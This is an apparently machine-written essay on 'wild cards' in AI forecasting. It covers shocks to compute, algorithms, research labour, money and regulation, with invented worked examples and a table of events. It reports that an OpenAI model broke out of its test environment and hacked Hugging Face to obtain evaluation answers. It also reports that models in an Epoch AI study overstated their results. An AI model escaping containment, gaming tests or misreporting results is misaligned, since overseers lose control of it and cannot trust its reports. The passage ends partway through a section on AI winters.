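# Wild cards in AI forecasting: reasoning about shocks that could speed up or slow down progress

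## What a wild card is, and why an AI forecast needs room for one

A wild card is an event that people think is unlikely, or whose timing they cannot predict, and that would greatly change a trend if it happened. The financial crisis of 2007–08 and the COVID-19 pandemic are standard examples. Futurists brought the term into business and government planning in the early 1990s. The idea matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because most AI forecasts extend a trend and leave out events that might disrupt it.

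The problem is worst for people who buy things that last. A navy that orders a ship now may still be sailing it decades later, and the ship's design depends on a guess about how capable AI will become in that time. Published forecasts vary too widely to help much with that guess. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed them for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They report that in early 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most valuable cognitive work at least as well as people, would arrive in about 2033. The latest large survey of AI researchers, from 2023, gave a 50% chance of something similar by 2047. Some heads of leading AI companies expected it within one to four years.

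Those dates do not all refer to the same thing. Metaculus needs criteria that somebody can check, and its bar is lower than many definitions of AGI. The 2023 survey set a higher bar, asking about machines that outperform humans at every task. Other writers compare AI with the best human professionals, or with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, a scale on which GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57. Others define the target by its effects, as a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. These different definitions explain only some of the disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

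### The baseline forecast

A baseline forecast assumes that present trends continue without a shock. In an invented example, a measure of AI ability is 1 at the start of 2026 and doubles every year, and AI needs a score of 16 to do a certain job. After $t$ years the score is $2^t$, so it reaches 16 after four years, and the baseline forecast is that AI will be able to do the job at the start of 2030.

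That calculation can't show that the trend is about to break. The doubling time comes from past years, so it reflects whatever drove progress then, such as money, chips, researchers and a working supply chain. If one of these fails in 2028, the forecast line still rises, because the equation has no term for it. An error band doesn't help much, because forecasters usually base it on how widely past points scatter around the line. That scatter measures how much the score varies while the process runs, not the chance that the process stops.

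A trend line fitted to a long period already reflects the ups and downs in that period. If ten years of data include two slumps, the slope is lower because of them, and a forecaster who then subtracts more for slumps of the same kind counts them twice. The baseline omits only shocks that are bigger than those in its data or different in kind.

Bengston observed in *Wild Cards in Natural Resource Planning* that planners and policymakers typically assume existing trends will continue without major disruption. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that their own analysis largely assumes investment and improvement in AI will persist. They name several things that could end this trend, including a technical plateau, a shortage of compute (the computing power used to develop and run AI), tighter credit and a public backlash, but they don't develop those scenarios. Leaving them out is a sensible way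 to keep a review to a manageable length, but someone deciding whether to buy a ship would need to consider them.

### From futures studies to AI

The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, the French consultancy BIPE Conseil and the Institute for the Future in California introduced the term "wild card" in a joint 1992 report, *Wild Cards: A Multinational Perspective*, for developments with a relatively low probability and a probably high impact. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Copenhagen institute added in *Using The Future* that a wild card must happen fairly quickly and with little warning. It also gave the main argument for considering wild cards: any given one is unlikely within ten years, but it is very likely that some wild card will arrive in every decade.

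As an invented example, suppose that twenty events could each upset a forecast, that each has a 5 per cent chance of happening in a decade, and that none affects the others. The chance that at least one happens is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 per cent. A forecaster who considers each event separately and drops it as too improbable is therefore more likely than not to leave out something that happens.

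John Petersen, an American futurist, popularized the term with the book *Out of the Blue* in the late 1990s. An adaptation from the book, *Wild Cards* (2001), gives four conditions. The event must be global and directly affect the human condition; be potentially disruptive, for good or ill; be beyond the control of any single institution, group or individual; and move fast. Petersen applied these strictly, excluding world wars because the aggressor at least sees them coming, and the movement of women into the workforce in the 1950s because it was slow enough for society to adjust.

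This definition is too strict for AI. A war over Taiwan would not count as a wild card, because somebody would have planned it, and a pause that governments negotiated in public might not count either. A takeover of AI research by AI systems might not count if it happened gradually. Yet any of these could change the trend, which is what a forecaster cares about. Mendonca, Cunha and colleagues (2004), in *Wild cards, weak signals and organisational improvisation*, described wild cards as sudden and unique incidents that can be turning points in a trend, which is closer to what an AI forecast needs. Five years later, *Venturing into the Wilderness* added that a wild card may also create a trend where none existed.

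Estimates of how often wild cards occur depend heavily on the definition used. Under Petersen's definition, the crash of 1929 and the Depression after it were probably the last true wild card of the twentieth century. The Copenhagen institute counts later events, including the oil crises of the 1970s, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Asian financial crisis of 1997.

Wild cards are easy to confuse with three related ideas, the best known of which is the black swan. In the *Prologue to The Black Swan*, which the University of St Andrews reproduces, Nassim Nicholas Taleb describes a black swan as an event whose possibility nothing in the past convincingly points to, whose impact is extreme, and which people explain afterwards in ways that make it look predictable. Some writers treat the two terms as synonyms, as in The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* (2026), a piece for security planners.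 The Copenhagen institute distinguishes them because people can imagine a wild card beforehand, even if they prepare for it badly, while a black swan seems unimaginable until it occurs. That distinction seems more useful. Planners already consider a Taiwan war possible, so it isn't a black swan for them, and they should include it in the forecast.

A weak signal is a piece of information, whereas a wild card is an event. Silva (2013), in *Wild Cards*, a review of the research literature, traces the idea of weak signals mainly to the management theorist Igor Ansoff, who wrote in the 1970s and 1980s about early, partial and imperfect warnings of change. Researchers have not always distinguished the two, and Silva cites one author who defined weak signals as phenomena of low probability and high impact, which is nearly the definition of a wild card. Once somebody has named a wild card, it is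 fairly natural to think of signs that might come before it, but starting from a stray sign and working forward to the event is much harder.

An ordinary forecast error can also make a forecast miss, and it needs no event, only a misjudged slope. If ability in the invented trend really doubles every fourteen months instead of every twelve, four doublings take 56 months and AI can do the job eight months later than forecast. A rough way to tell such an error from a wild card is to check whether the old data are still useful. After an ordinary error they are, and a few new points will improve the fit. After a wild card, the old data describe a process that no longer exists, so adding new points to them makes the fit worse. Unfortunately, the two can look identical for the first year or so.

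### Risk and deep uncertainty

Wild cards are hard to forecast because their odds are often unknown. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. As Econlib's *Risk versus Uncertainty, or Mr. Slate versus Great-Aunt Matilda* summarizes it, risk is present when future events have a measurable probability, and uncertainty is present when their likelihood is indefinite or incalculable. A fire insurer with records of a million houses faces risk, while a government wondering whether rival powers will agree to halt the training of large AI models faces uncertainty, because it has no comparable records.

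In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of very long-term policy, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) define deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the model that connects the driving forces, the probabilities to put into it, and how to value the outcomes. They also warn that the long-term future may depend on factors that are hard to imagine from today's experience, so it is natural to add the list of possible outcomes as a fourth.

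AI forecasting fits this description well. Forecasters disagree about the model, for instance over how much AI will speed up AI research. They also disagree about the odds, and discussion does not reliably help. Sarma and colleagues point to a tournament on existential risk in which skilled forecasters and subject experts still differed substantially about AI after months of structured deliberation.

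Planners should often write down the odds they are assuming, since anyone who signs a contract has in effect bet on some set of odds. But several well-informed people will write down different numbers, and nothing will settle the disagreement before the planner has to sign. Averaging the numbers into a single figure hides that disagreement. Lempert and colleagues worried that someone would then tune a plan carefully to that best guess and a surprise would make it fail.

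### Five things a forecaster may not know

"We can't predict wild cards" runs together several kinds of ignorance, and they do different damage to a forecast.

Whether an event will happen is a separate question from when. The Copenhagen institute notes that some wild cards, such as pandemics and financial meltdowns, will almost certainly come eventually, but could as easily come next century as next year. A slump in investment is probably of this type, whereas a binding worldwide halt to AI development may never happen. The distinction matters a lot when planning a ship with a thirty-year life. An event that is certain to come at an unknown date will quite possibly come while the ship is in service, but if an event may never come, planners have to judge whether to spend anything on it.

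The order in which shocks arrive can change a forecast by years. Suppose two shocks hit the invented trend, one at the start of 2027 and one at the start of 2029. One permanently doubles the speed of progress, and the other stops progress for two years. If the stop comes first, ability has doubled once by 2027, stays level until 2029, and then doubles three more times at two doublings a year, reaching the target in mid-2030. If the speed-up comes first, those three doublings are finished by mid-2028, before the stop begins, so the target is reached two years earlier. This example ignores the possibility that one event makes the other more likely, which Petersen thought typical of wild cards.

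The size of a shock's effect may be unknown even when the event is certain. Forecasters can express it as a speed multiplier, the factor by which the shock changes the pace of progress, and state how long the change lasts. They should measure the effect against what would have happened anyway, so a dramatic event can have a much smaller effect than it first appears to. The Copenhagen institute's example is the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, which set the time and place of a European war that was very likely to come soon anyway. Sometimes even the direction of the effect is unclear. A war could slow AI progress by cutting the supply of chips, but it could also speed it up by frightening governments into spending heavily on AI.

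The remaining unknown is the event that nobody has listed. Hauptman and Steinmüller (2018) point out that an unknown unknown stops being one as soon as analysts identify it. In their view, the best analysts can do is work with proxies, which are invented events that stand in for the real surprise. A proxy can help test whether a plan would survive a sudden loss of chips, whatever the cause, but not estimate how often such losses happen. People also invent proxies from what they remember, so a set of them will tend to resemble the last few crises. A forecast therefore needs to set aside some probability for events that nobody has named, though how much is a matter of judgement.

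### Faster or slower, and at what

Accelerators are events that make AI progress faster than the baseline, and decelerators make it slower or halt it for a time. A shock is either kind of event, including those nobody thought of. These definitions don't specify what kind of progress speeds up or slows down.

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasts often conflate: the moment a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; its spread into widely used products and workflows; and measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. The gaps between stages can be long. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector trailed the first adoption by two to four decades. But they can also be short, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. In the 2023 survey, the median date for full automation of labour was 2116, 69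 years after the date for machines that outperform people at every task. Part of that difference reflects the wording of the questions, since answers in these surveys are very sensitive to wording, but part reflects respondents' belief that tasks will be automated some time after machines become able to do them.

A forecast needs separate entries for shocks to capability and shocks to adoption. A better training method would raise what the best systems can do, though perhaps nobody outside one company would notice for some months. A court ruling that made hospitals liable for an AI system's advice would slow adoption in hospitals but leave the best systems as capable as before. Capability and adoption also affect each other. A developer that loses customers has less money for its next model, and Sarma and colleagues suggest that sufficiently capable systems might speed up their own deployment.

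Whether a planner should watch AI's capabilities or its economic effects depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues advise basing safety and security measures on capability, because a dangerous ability can do harm before many people have it, while policy on jobs and education can wait for effects in the economy. A ban on AI in offices might give a labour ministry several extra years, but it would give the navy's designers almost no extra time if a rival's laboratories kept working.

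## Events that could speed up or slow down AI progress

AI developers need six inputs to make progress: compute, algorithms (the methods they use to train and run a model), data, research labour, money, and permission to build and deploy. A shock speeds up or slows down progress by changing how much of at least one input they have. Sorting events by input is useful because the input largely determines how soon an event has an effect and how long the effect lasts. For example, a government can stop a product in a day, but replacing a chip factory takes years.

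Forecasters often combine compute and algorithms into one quantity, effective compute. If $C$ is the amount of compute and $A$ is how much developers get out of each unit, effective compute is $E = C \times A$, so doublings of $C$ and doublings of $A$ add up. If each doubled once a year, $E$ would double twice a year. An event that stopped compute from growing would leave one doubling a year, a speed multiplier of 0.5. An event that made algorithms improve twice as fast would give three doublings a year, a multiplier of only 1.5. This example is a bit too simple, since researchers need compute to test new algorithms and a chip shortage would slow down both. But it shows why a huge change in one input can have a moderate effect on the growth of effective compute.

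Some events raise AI ability once without changing how fast it grows afterward. A trick that halves the cost of training adds one extra doubling, or six months of progress in this example.

### Compute

The most serious threat to the supply of compute is probably a war or blockade that stops chip production in Taiwan. Nvidia and other American firms design most AI chips, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association (2021), in *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, estimated that Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips. They thought other countries would need at least three years and $350 billion to replace the island's contract factories. TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona, so Taiwan's share is probably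 lower now. Sarma and colleagues use a Taiwan crisis as an example of an event that needs comprehensive planning even if people think it unlikely.

Even a complete stop would leave developers with the chips they already have. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they start a year with 100 units of compute and would normally add another 100. If they lose 90 of the new units, their compute grows to 110 units, which is about 0.14 doublings instead of one. If algorithmic efficiency still doubles once a year, total progress falls from 2 doublings to 1.14, a multiplier of 0.57. The true figure could be lower, because researchers would have less compute for experiments than they had planned. It could also be higher, because companies could move chips from serving customers to research, which would protect capability progress but hurt adoption. Stocks of finished chips would probably delay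 the effect by some months.

An electricity shortage would limit compute more gradually, slowing its growth until new supply arrived but having little effect on data centres already running. Companies usually know well in advance that a power station or grid connection will be late, so they can build elsewhere, buy generators or accept slower growth.

A sharp fall in the cost of compute would speed up AI progress. The nearest recent example is the system that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *AI Scenarios 2030* (British Government Office for Science, 2026) describes it as trained at a fraction of the cost of Western competitors. A saving like that comes from using chips more efficiently, not from cheaper chips, but it has a similar effect on a developer's budget. Rivals can copy a software saving within months, whereas a new kind of chip takes years to design, manufacture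 and install. Cheaper training doesn't seem to have made companies spend less, since the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital expenditure between 2023 and 2025.

### Algorithms and data

Reasoning models have already been one large accelerator of this kind. They work through a problem step by step before answering, and developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models.

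The size of the effect depends on the measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. It originally estimated that this length doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's 2026 update, puts the newer rate at tenfold a year. At that rate the length doubles every 3.6 months, about 1.9 times as fast as in the original estimate.

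The same commentary argues that this won't last. Suppose a developer spends 1 per cent of its training compute on reinforcement learning (an invented figure). Increasing that tenfold raises total training compute by only 9 per cent. Another tenfold increase would almost double the total, and from then on reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as the total. The commentary therefore predicted that a slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027. That slowdown is hard to see so far, at least at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, where METR found in November 2026 that progress had sped up. But METR used a different measure, and 2027 hasn't started.

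Most new methods have much smaller effects. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes Muon, an optimiser (the routine that adjusts a model during training) developed in 2024. It cut the training time in a small public contest by 21 per cent, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. If algorithms double in efficiency every year, as in the invented example, that is a one-time gain of about four months of algorithmic progress, and only if the saving carries over to much larger models. The baseline already includes a steady supply of improvements like Muon, so a forecaster shouldn't add each one as a separate accelerator.

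A company can use a new method in its next training run, so the method may improve its models within a few months. Outsiders may find out about the improvement later and may never learn what caused it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research and wouldn't share details. The title is a commentator's estimate of the jump.

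Developers could also run short of data, or reach a technical ceiling at which more compute and cleverer training bring little improvement. A data shortage should be easier to overcome, since reinforcement learning trains models on tasks that a computer can check and needs less new human text. That works much better for mathematics and code than for diplomacy, for example, so a shortage might slow some abilities without affecting others. It would probably take several disappointing models to confirm either problem, and a ceiling would last until somebody found a different approach, which could happen next year or decades from now.

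The best recent source on short-run limits to AI progress is METR (2026). *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* found no evidence that limits on data, algorithms or compute would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. METR wasn't confident in this finding, because its view of these limits had changed several times as it saw more information. Twelve months is also a short horizon for long-term investments such as ships. The Government Office for Science still includes a path on which progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks in 2030. Even on that path, companies could gain a good deal by finding better uses for the systems they have.

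### Research labour

AI that automates AI research could speed up progress the most, because better AI could do better research, which could produce even better AI. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system develops its own successor without human help. Nobody has reported reaching that point, and people disagree about how far companies have come and what remains to be done.

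AI companies certainly use AI a lot in their own work. OpenAI reported in 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes this figure along with OpenAI's caution that such numbers do not measure research progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies each researcher's total output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Other people at METR disagree with that conclusion, which depends heavily on the assumption about the new code.

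METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence on the overall effect. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. Scores on Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

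METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. If compute growth stays the same, algorithmic progress has to speed up by more than the total pace does. In the invented example, doubling the total pace means going from two doublings a year to four. Compute still supplies one, so algorithms have to supply three instead of one. METR's staff had thought a large acceleration would be surprising for roughly this reason. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and thought other causes had mattered a great deal in late 2025.

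Outsiders can't check most of this. METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes would be commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust its judgement about evidence that, by its own account, allowed several plausible interpretations.

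The public evidence could overstate or understate AI progress. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may make AI look more capable than it is, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look better by comparison. But some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated growth in practical usefulness. METR seems right to have given little weight to Anthropic employees' own estimate that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a randomized trial in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools were making them faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it shows that self-reports can be unreliable but is a poor guide to what AI can do now.

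*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study that tested whether AI could carry out a research project alone. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor, the type of chip used for AI, and no internet access. The task was to invent a training technique that would match a recent human one, which neither model had seen. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. After adjusting for that, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent.

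Both models also reran nearly identical experiments, which allowed their scores to improve by chance, and then overstated the results. Newer models still couldn't fully solve the task, even though their training data probably included the human paper, so the difficulty lay in both coming up with an idea and carrying it out.

One technique is a tiny sample, and the human method was presumably better than what many other human projects produced. But other tests had similar results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which AI agents worked on questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on Epoch AI's own work, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, and found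 that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

METR and Epoch AI could easily both be right. Suppose a research project takes six weeks of coding and running experiments, and four weeks of choosing what to try and judging the results. If AI does the first part six times as fast, that part takes one week and the whole project takes five weeks instead of ten, so research is twice as fast even though AI can't do the project alone. If the coding and experiments took no time, the project would still take four weeks, which is only 2.5 times as fast. A much larger speed-up would require AI to get better at choosing and judging, which it did badly in Epoch AI's test.

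The key question is how quickly AI improves at judgement. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and stresses that METR saw no clear bottleneck. The extrapolation could be correct, but it assumes that AI will improve at judgement as quickly as it did at coding, and the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence for the doubling.

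For now, a forecaster could reasonably use a multiplier of around 2 for one leading company, relative to the trend before October 2025, with a range at least as wide as METR's. Applying that multiplier to a trend fitted to the past year would count the speed-up twice. A forecaster should treat full automation as a separate event and estimate its probability separately.

### Money

Developers pay for research with revenue and with money from investors. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. A company growing that fast can buy a lot of compute even if investors become nervous, but it may also have signed contracts that assume the growth will continue.

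In a financing collapse, companies would cancel future orders first. Chips they had already ordered would still arrive, and they would probably finish data centres that were nearly complete, so compute might keep growing for a year or more after the money stopped. The slowdown would then last until investors returned or revenue caught up. Some of the lost progress might come back sooner, because others could buy a bankrupt company's chips cheaply.

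Falling share prices are an unreliable sign that such a collapse has begun. A lower share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money but doesn't reduce the cash it already has, so any effect on progress would come later. Share prices can also fall because AI is working. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell on 30 November after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was replacing outside software with its own, which Claude had helped it to build faster. Shares in Anthropic, which had gone public earlier that month, rose 5 per cent the same day, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report.

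A state crash programme would add money, and the government might also pool the chips and researchers of rival companies, give them priority for electricity and waive planning rules. The usual precedent is the Manhattan Project, which tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, about three years after the US Army took charge of the work. That pace would be hard to match in AI because private companies already compete for the scarce chips and people. In the first year, a government would mostly be reallocating these. Pooling them might help the largest training runs, but it would end the competition that pushed companies to work fast. New factories and power stations would add more capacity later, but they take years to build. There is no good estimate of how much a crash programme would speed up AI progress, so any number a forecaster uses will be a guess.

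### Permission to build and deploy

Governments can restrict deployment quickly. In June 2026, a US export-control directive kept Claude Fable 5 off the public market (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to users the White House had approved (Mowshowitz, *GPT-5.6*). Both models were in wider use later that summer. Such restrictions delay adoption and may cost a company revenue, but its own researchers can still use the model, so the effect on capability is small unless the restrictions last.

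Serious accidents can lead to broader limits on AI development. In July 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the test answers. The model was loose for a week before OpenAI realized. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #179 Part 1* that, partly in response, more than 1,290 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to control the pace of automated AI development. In September Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for slower progress, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed.

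Politicians were less keen than the companies. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several proposals in Congress, including one that would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk" and another that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. President Trump dismissed the companies' calls, and the Speaker of the House said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War playbook".

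Amodei made a more detailed proposal on 30 November. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the authorities block unsafe models, and put independent evaluators inside companies. It would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, while critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* want a ban. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that the rules on risk reports and testing would do much to constrain a company determined to get around them.

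The effect of the waiting period depends on how much AI is accelerating research. Suppose that a new model lets researchers work 20 per cent faster. During a 75-day wait, they do work that would have taken 62.5 days with the new model, so the wait delays them by 12.5 days. If the new model doubled their speed, the delay would be 37.5 days. The rule would therefore slow a runaway process considerably while hardly affecting today's gradual improvement.

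Anthropic has voluntarily started on a smaller version. It delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. It is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on that model's successor. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and plans to move over 100 more. Smaller research projects continue during the delay, so the company will probably lose less than six weeks of progress. Even if it lost six weeks every year, progress at twice the old trend would slow only to about 1.8 times that trend.

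Pacing is a visible attempt to slow AI progress, but it hasn't clearly done so yet. *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing frontier models after September and said they meant to moderate the pace of the work without stopping it. A binding law looks somewhat more likely after January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress, though Trump would still have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

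An international treaty would take longer, because rivals would need a way to check on each other. Either could last for years, but developers might make up some of the lost time by advancing unusually fast afterward if chips and ideas had kept accumulating during the pause.

### Events that could go either way

A war over Taiwan is the clearest example of an event that could either speed up or slow down AI progress, because it could both cut the supply of chips and push governments to spend more on AI. The net effect would probably change over time. Within months, before the shortage had its full effect, governments could take over chips that companies now use to serve customers, so military AI might advance faster in the first year and slower in the third. A navy would also care whose progress changed, since AI could speed up in one country and slow down in another with a different chip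 supply.

An accident could similarly produce a pause or a race. If people blame the technology, they may demand that everyone slow down. If they blame one careless company, its rivals may carry on. Governments that see the accident as a demonstration of a powerful weapon may want to get that weapon first. After the Hugging Face incident, companies called for restraint within weeks, while Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". By early December, the incident had led to voluntary measures and several bills, but no binding pause.

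When an event could either speed up or slow down progress, a forecaster should keep the two branches separate and say what would decide between them, rather than assume they cancel out and give the event a multiplier of 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI needs four more years to reach some level, and that a war is equally likely to double the pace or halve it. AI then gets there in either two years or eight. The average is five years, and neither outcome is close to the baseline of four. Shocks can also make one another more likely, as when a war frightens investors, so each row in the table below is only a starting point. The delays and durations in the table are rough judgements, except where the text above gives a source.

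| Event | Input affected first | Direction for capability | Delay before it has an effect | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistance in research | Research labour | Faster; about 2 times at Anthropic | Already under way | Unknown; could grow |
| Full automation of AI research | Research labour | Faster, perhaps by a lot | Months after it is achieved | Until compute or another input runs short |
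| New training method | Algorithms | Faster | Months | One-off gain, or a few years of faster progress |
| Sharp fall in the cost of compute | Compute | Faster | Months for software, years for chips | One-off gain unless costs keep falling faster |
| State crash programme | Money, compute, permission | Probably faster | Months to move resources, years to build | As long as political support |
| Loss of Taiwanese chip production | Compute | Slower | Some months | At least three years |
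| Power shortage | Compute | Slower | Gradual, usually with warning | Until new supply arrives |
| Data shortage | Data | Slower, unevenly across abilities | Gradual | Until developers find substitutes |
| Technical ceiling | Algorithms | Slower | Several model generations to confirm | Until someone finds a new approach |
| Financing collapse | Money | Slower | A year or more | Until investors return or revenue catches up |
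| Law or treaty that paces development | Permission | Slower | Months to years | While it is in force; some catching up later |
| Serious accident | Permission | Either | Weeks for reactions, months or more for law | Depends on the response |
| War over Taiwan | Compute, money | Either; may change over time | Months | Years |

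## How often surprises have broken trends in technology and AI

A list of possible shocks is of limited use to forecasters without some idea of how often such shocks happen. AI has been a field only since the mid-1950s, so its record is short, but forecasters can also use the longer records of older technologies. AI forecasters have also revised their predicted dates often enough to show how much events tend to surprise them.

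### Sudden jumps in older technologies

The most useful count is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group AI Impacts updated until 2020. The group looked for inventions that seemed to have caused abrupt progress, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. It then collected historical figures for related quantities, such as the weight of cotton one person could gin in a day. The final set covered 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans, book production and chess programs.

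They measured each jump in years of earlier progress. If a quantity rises from $x_0$ to $x_1$ over $t$ years, and had previously grown by $r$ a year, the size of the jump is

$$D = \frac{x_1 - x_0}{r} - t$$

AI Impacts measured a jump in a trend by how many years ahead of the old rate it put progress. In its example, a quantity stands at 600 and has been growing by 2 a year, so it would take 100 years to reach 800. If a new development takes it there in five years, the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. It called a jump robust if its staff judged that the old trend was clear enough for the new point to plainly depart from it.

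AI Impacts found 88 jumps in technological trends that each equaled more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, but only 20 were robust and only 14 were both robust and large. Ten events caused those 14, since one invention can affect several trends. The atomic bomb, for example, equaled about 7,000 years of earlier progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. Some famous inventions caused no jump of more than ten years in the trends measured. Penicillin caused none in American deaths from syphilis, and AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the boom in deep learning, caused none in error rates, though AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

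On average, a trend had one large, robust jump per thousand years. At that rate, any particular technology has about a 3 per cent chance of one in thirty years. The rate is low partly because some of the records go back thousands of years and have few early data. Nine of the ten events happened between 1858 and 1987. Counting only 1850 to 2020, there were nine events in 21 areas, or about one per area every 400 years, which raises the thirty-year chance to about 7 per cent.

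Even that figure is probably too high for technology in general. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its count as a loose upper bound. A smaller bias lowers the count, because its staff followed some trends for only short periods and could have missed jumps at other times.

The count also depends on which curve a forecaster would have drawn beforehand. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest sailing warships jumped more than ten years ahead of a linear or exponential trend eleven times, but never that far ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. The *Great Eastern*, an exceptionally large civilian ship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

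The ten-year threshold is a more serious problem for AI. In the invented trend where ability doubles every year, ten years of progress in one step would be a 1,024-fold jump. An accelerator that doubled the pace of AI progress wouldn't count, although it would halve the time to every target. AI Impacts' data include similar changes of pace. The doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43 after the printing press. After a discovery in the 1980s, the record temperature for superconductors went from rising 0.41 degrees a year to rising 5.7, about fourteen times as fast. AI Impacts noted these changes but didn't include them in its headline figures.

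Those figures also leave out slowdowns. The airspeed data stop in 1976, when an American SR-71 set a speed record for crewed jet aircraft that still stands. Anyone who extended the earlier trend would have been wrong for the fifty years since, even though there was no sudden jump.

The study is good evidence that enormous leaps are rare, but weak evidence about the smaller shocks that would be enough to make an AI forecast wrong. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts also put the default chance of a large leap quite low. It found the arguments that AGI would be an exception unconvincing, but did not rule them out.

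### AI winters

AI has had two major slowdowns, known as AI winters, in which funding collapsed. The first began in the 1970s, after researchers had failed to deliver on early promises. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning review of the field for Britain's Science Research Council, and British support for AI shrank to a few universities. In the United States, Congress had told the military to fund research with a direct military purpose, and by 1974 DARPA, the military's research agency, had cut its AI grants heavily.

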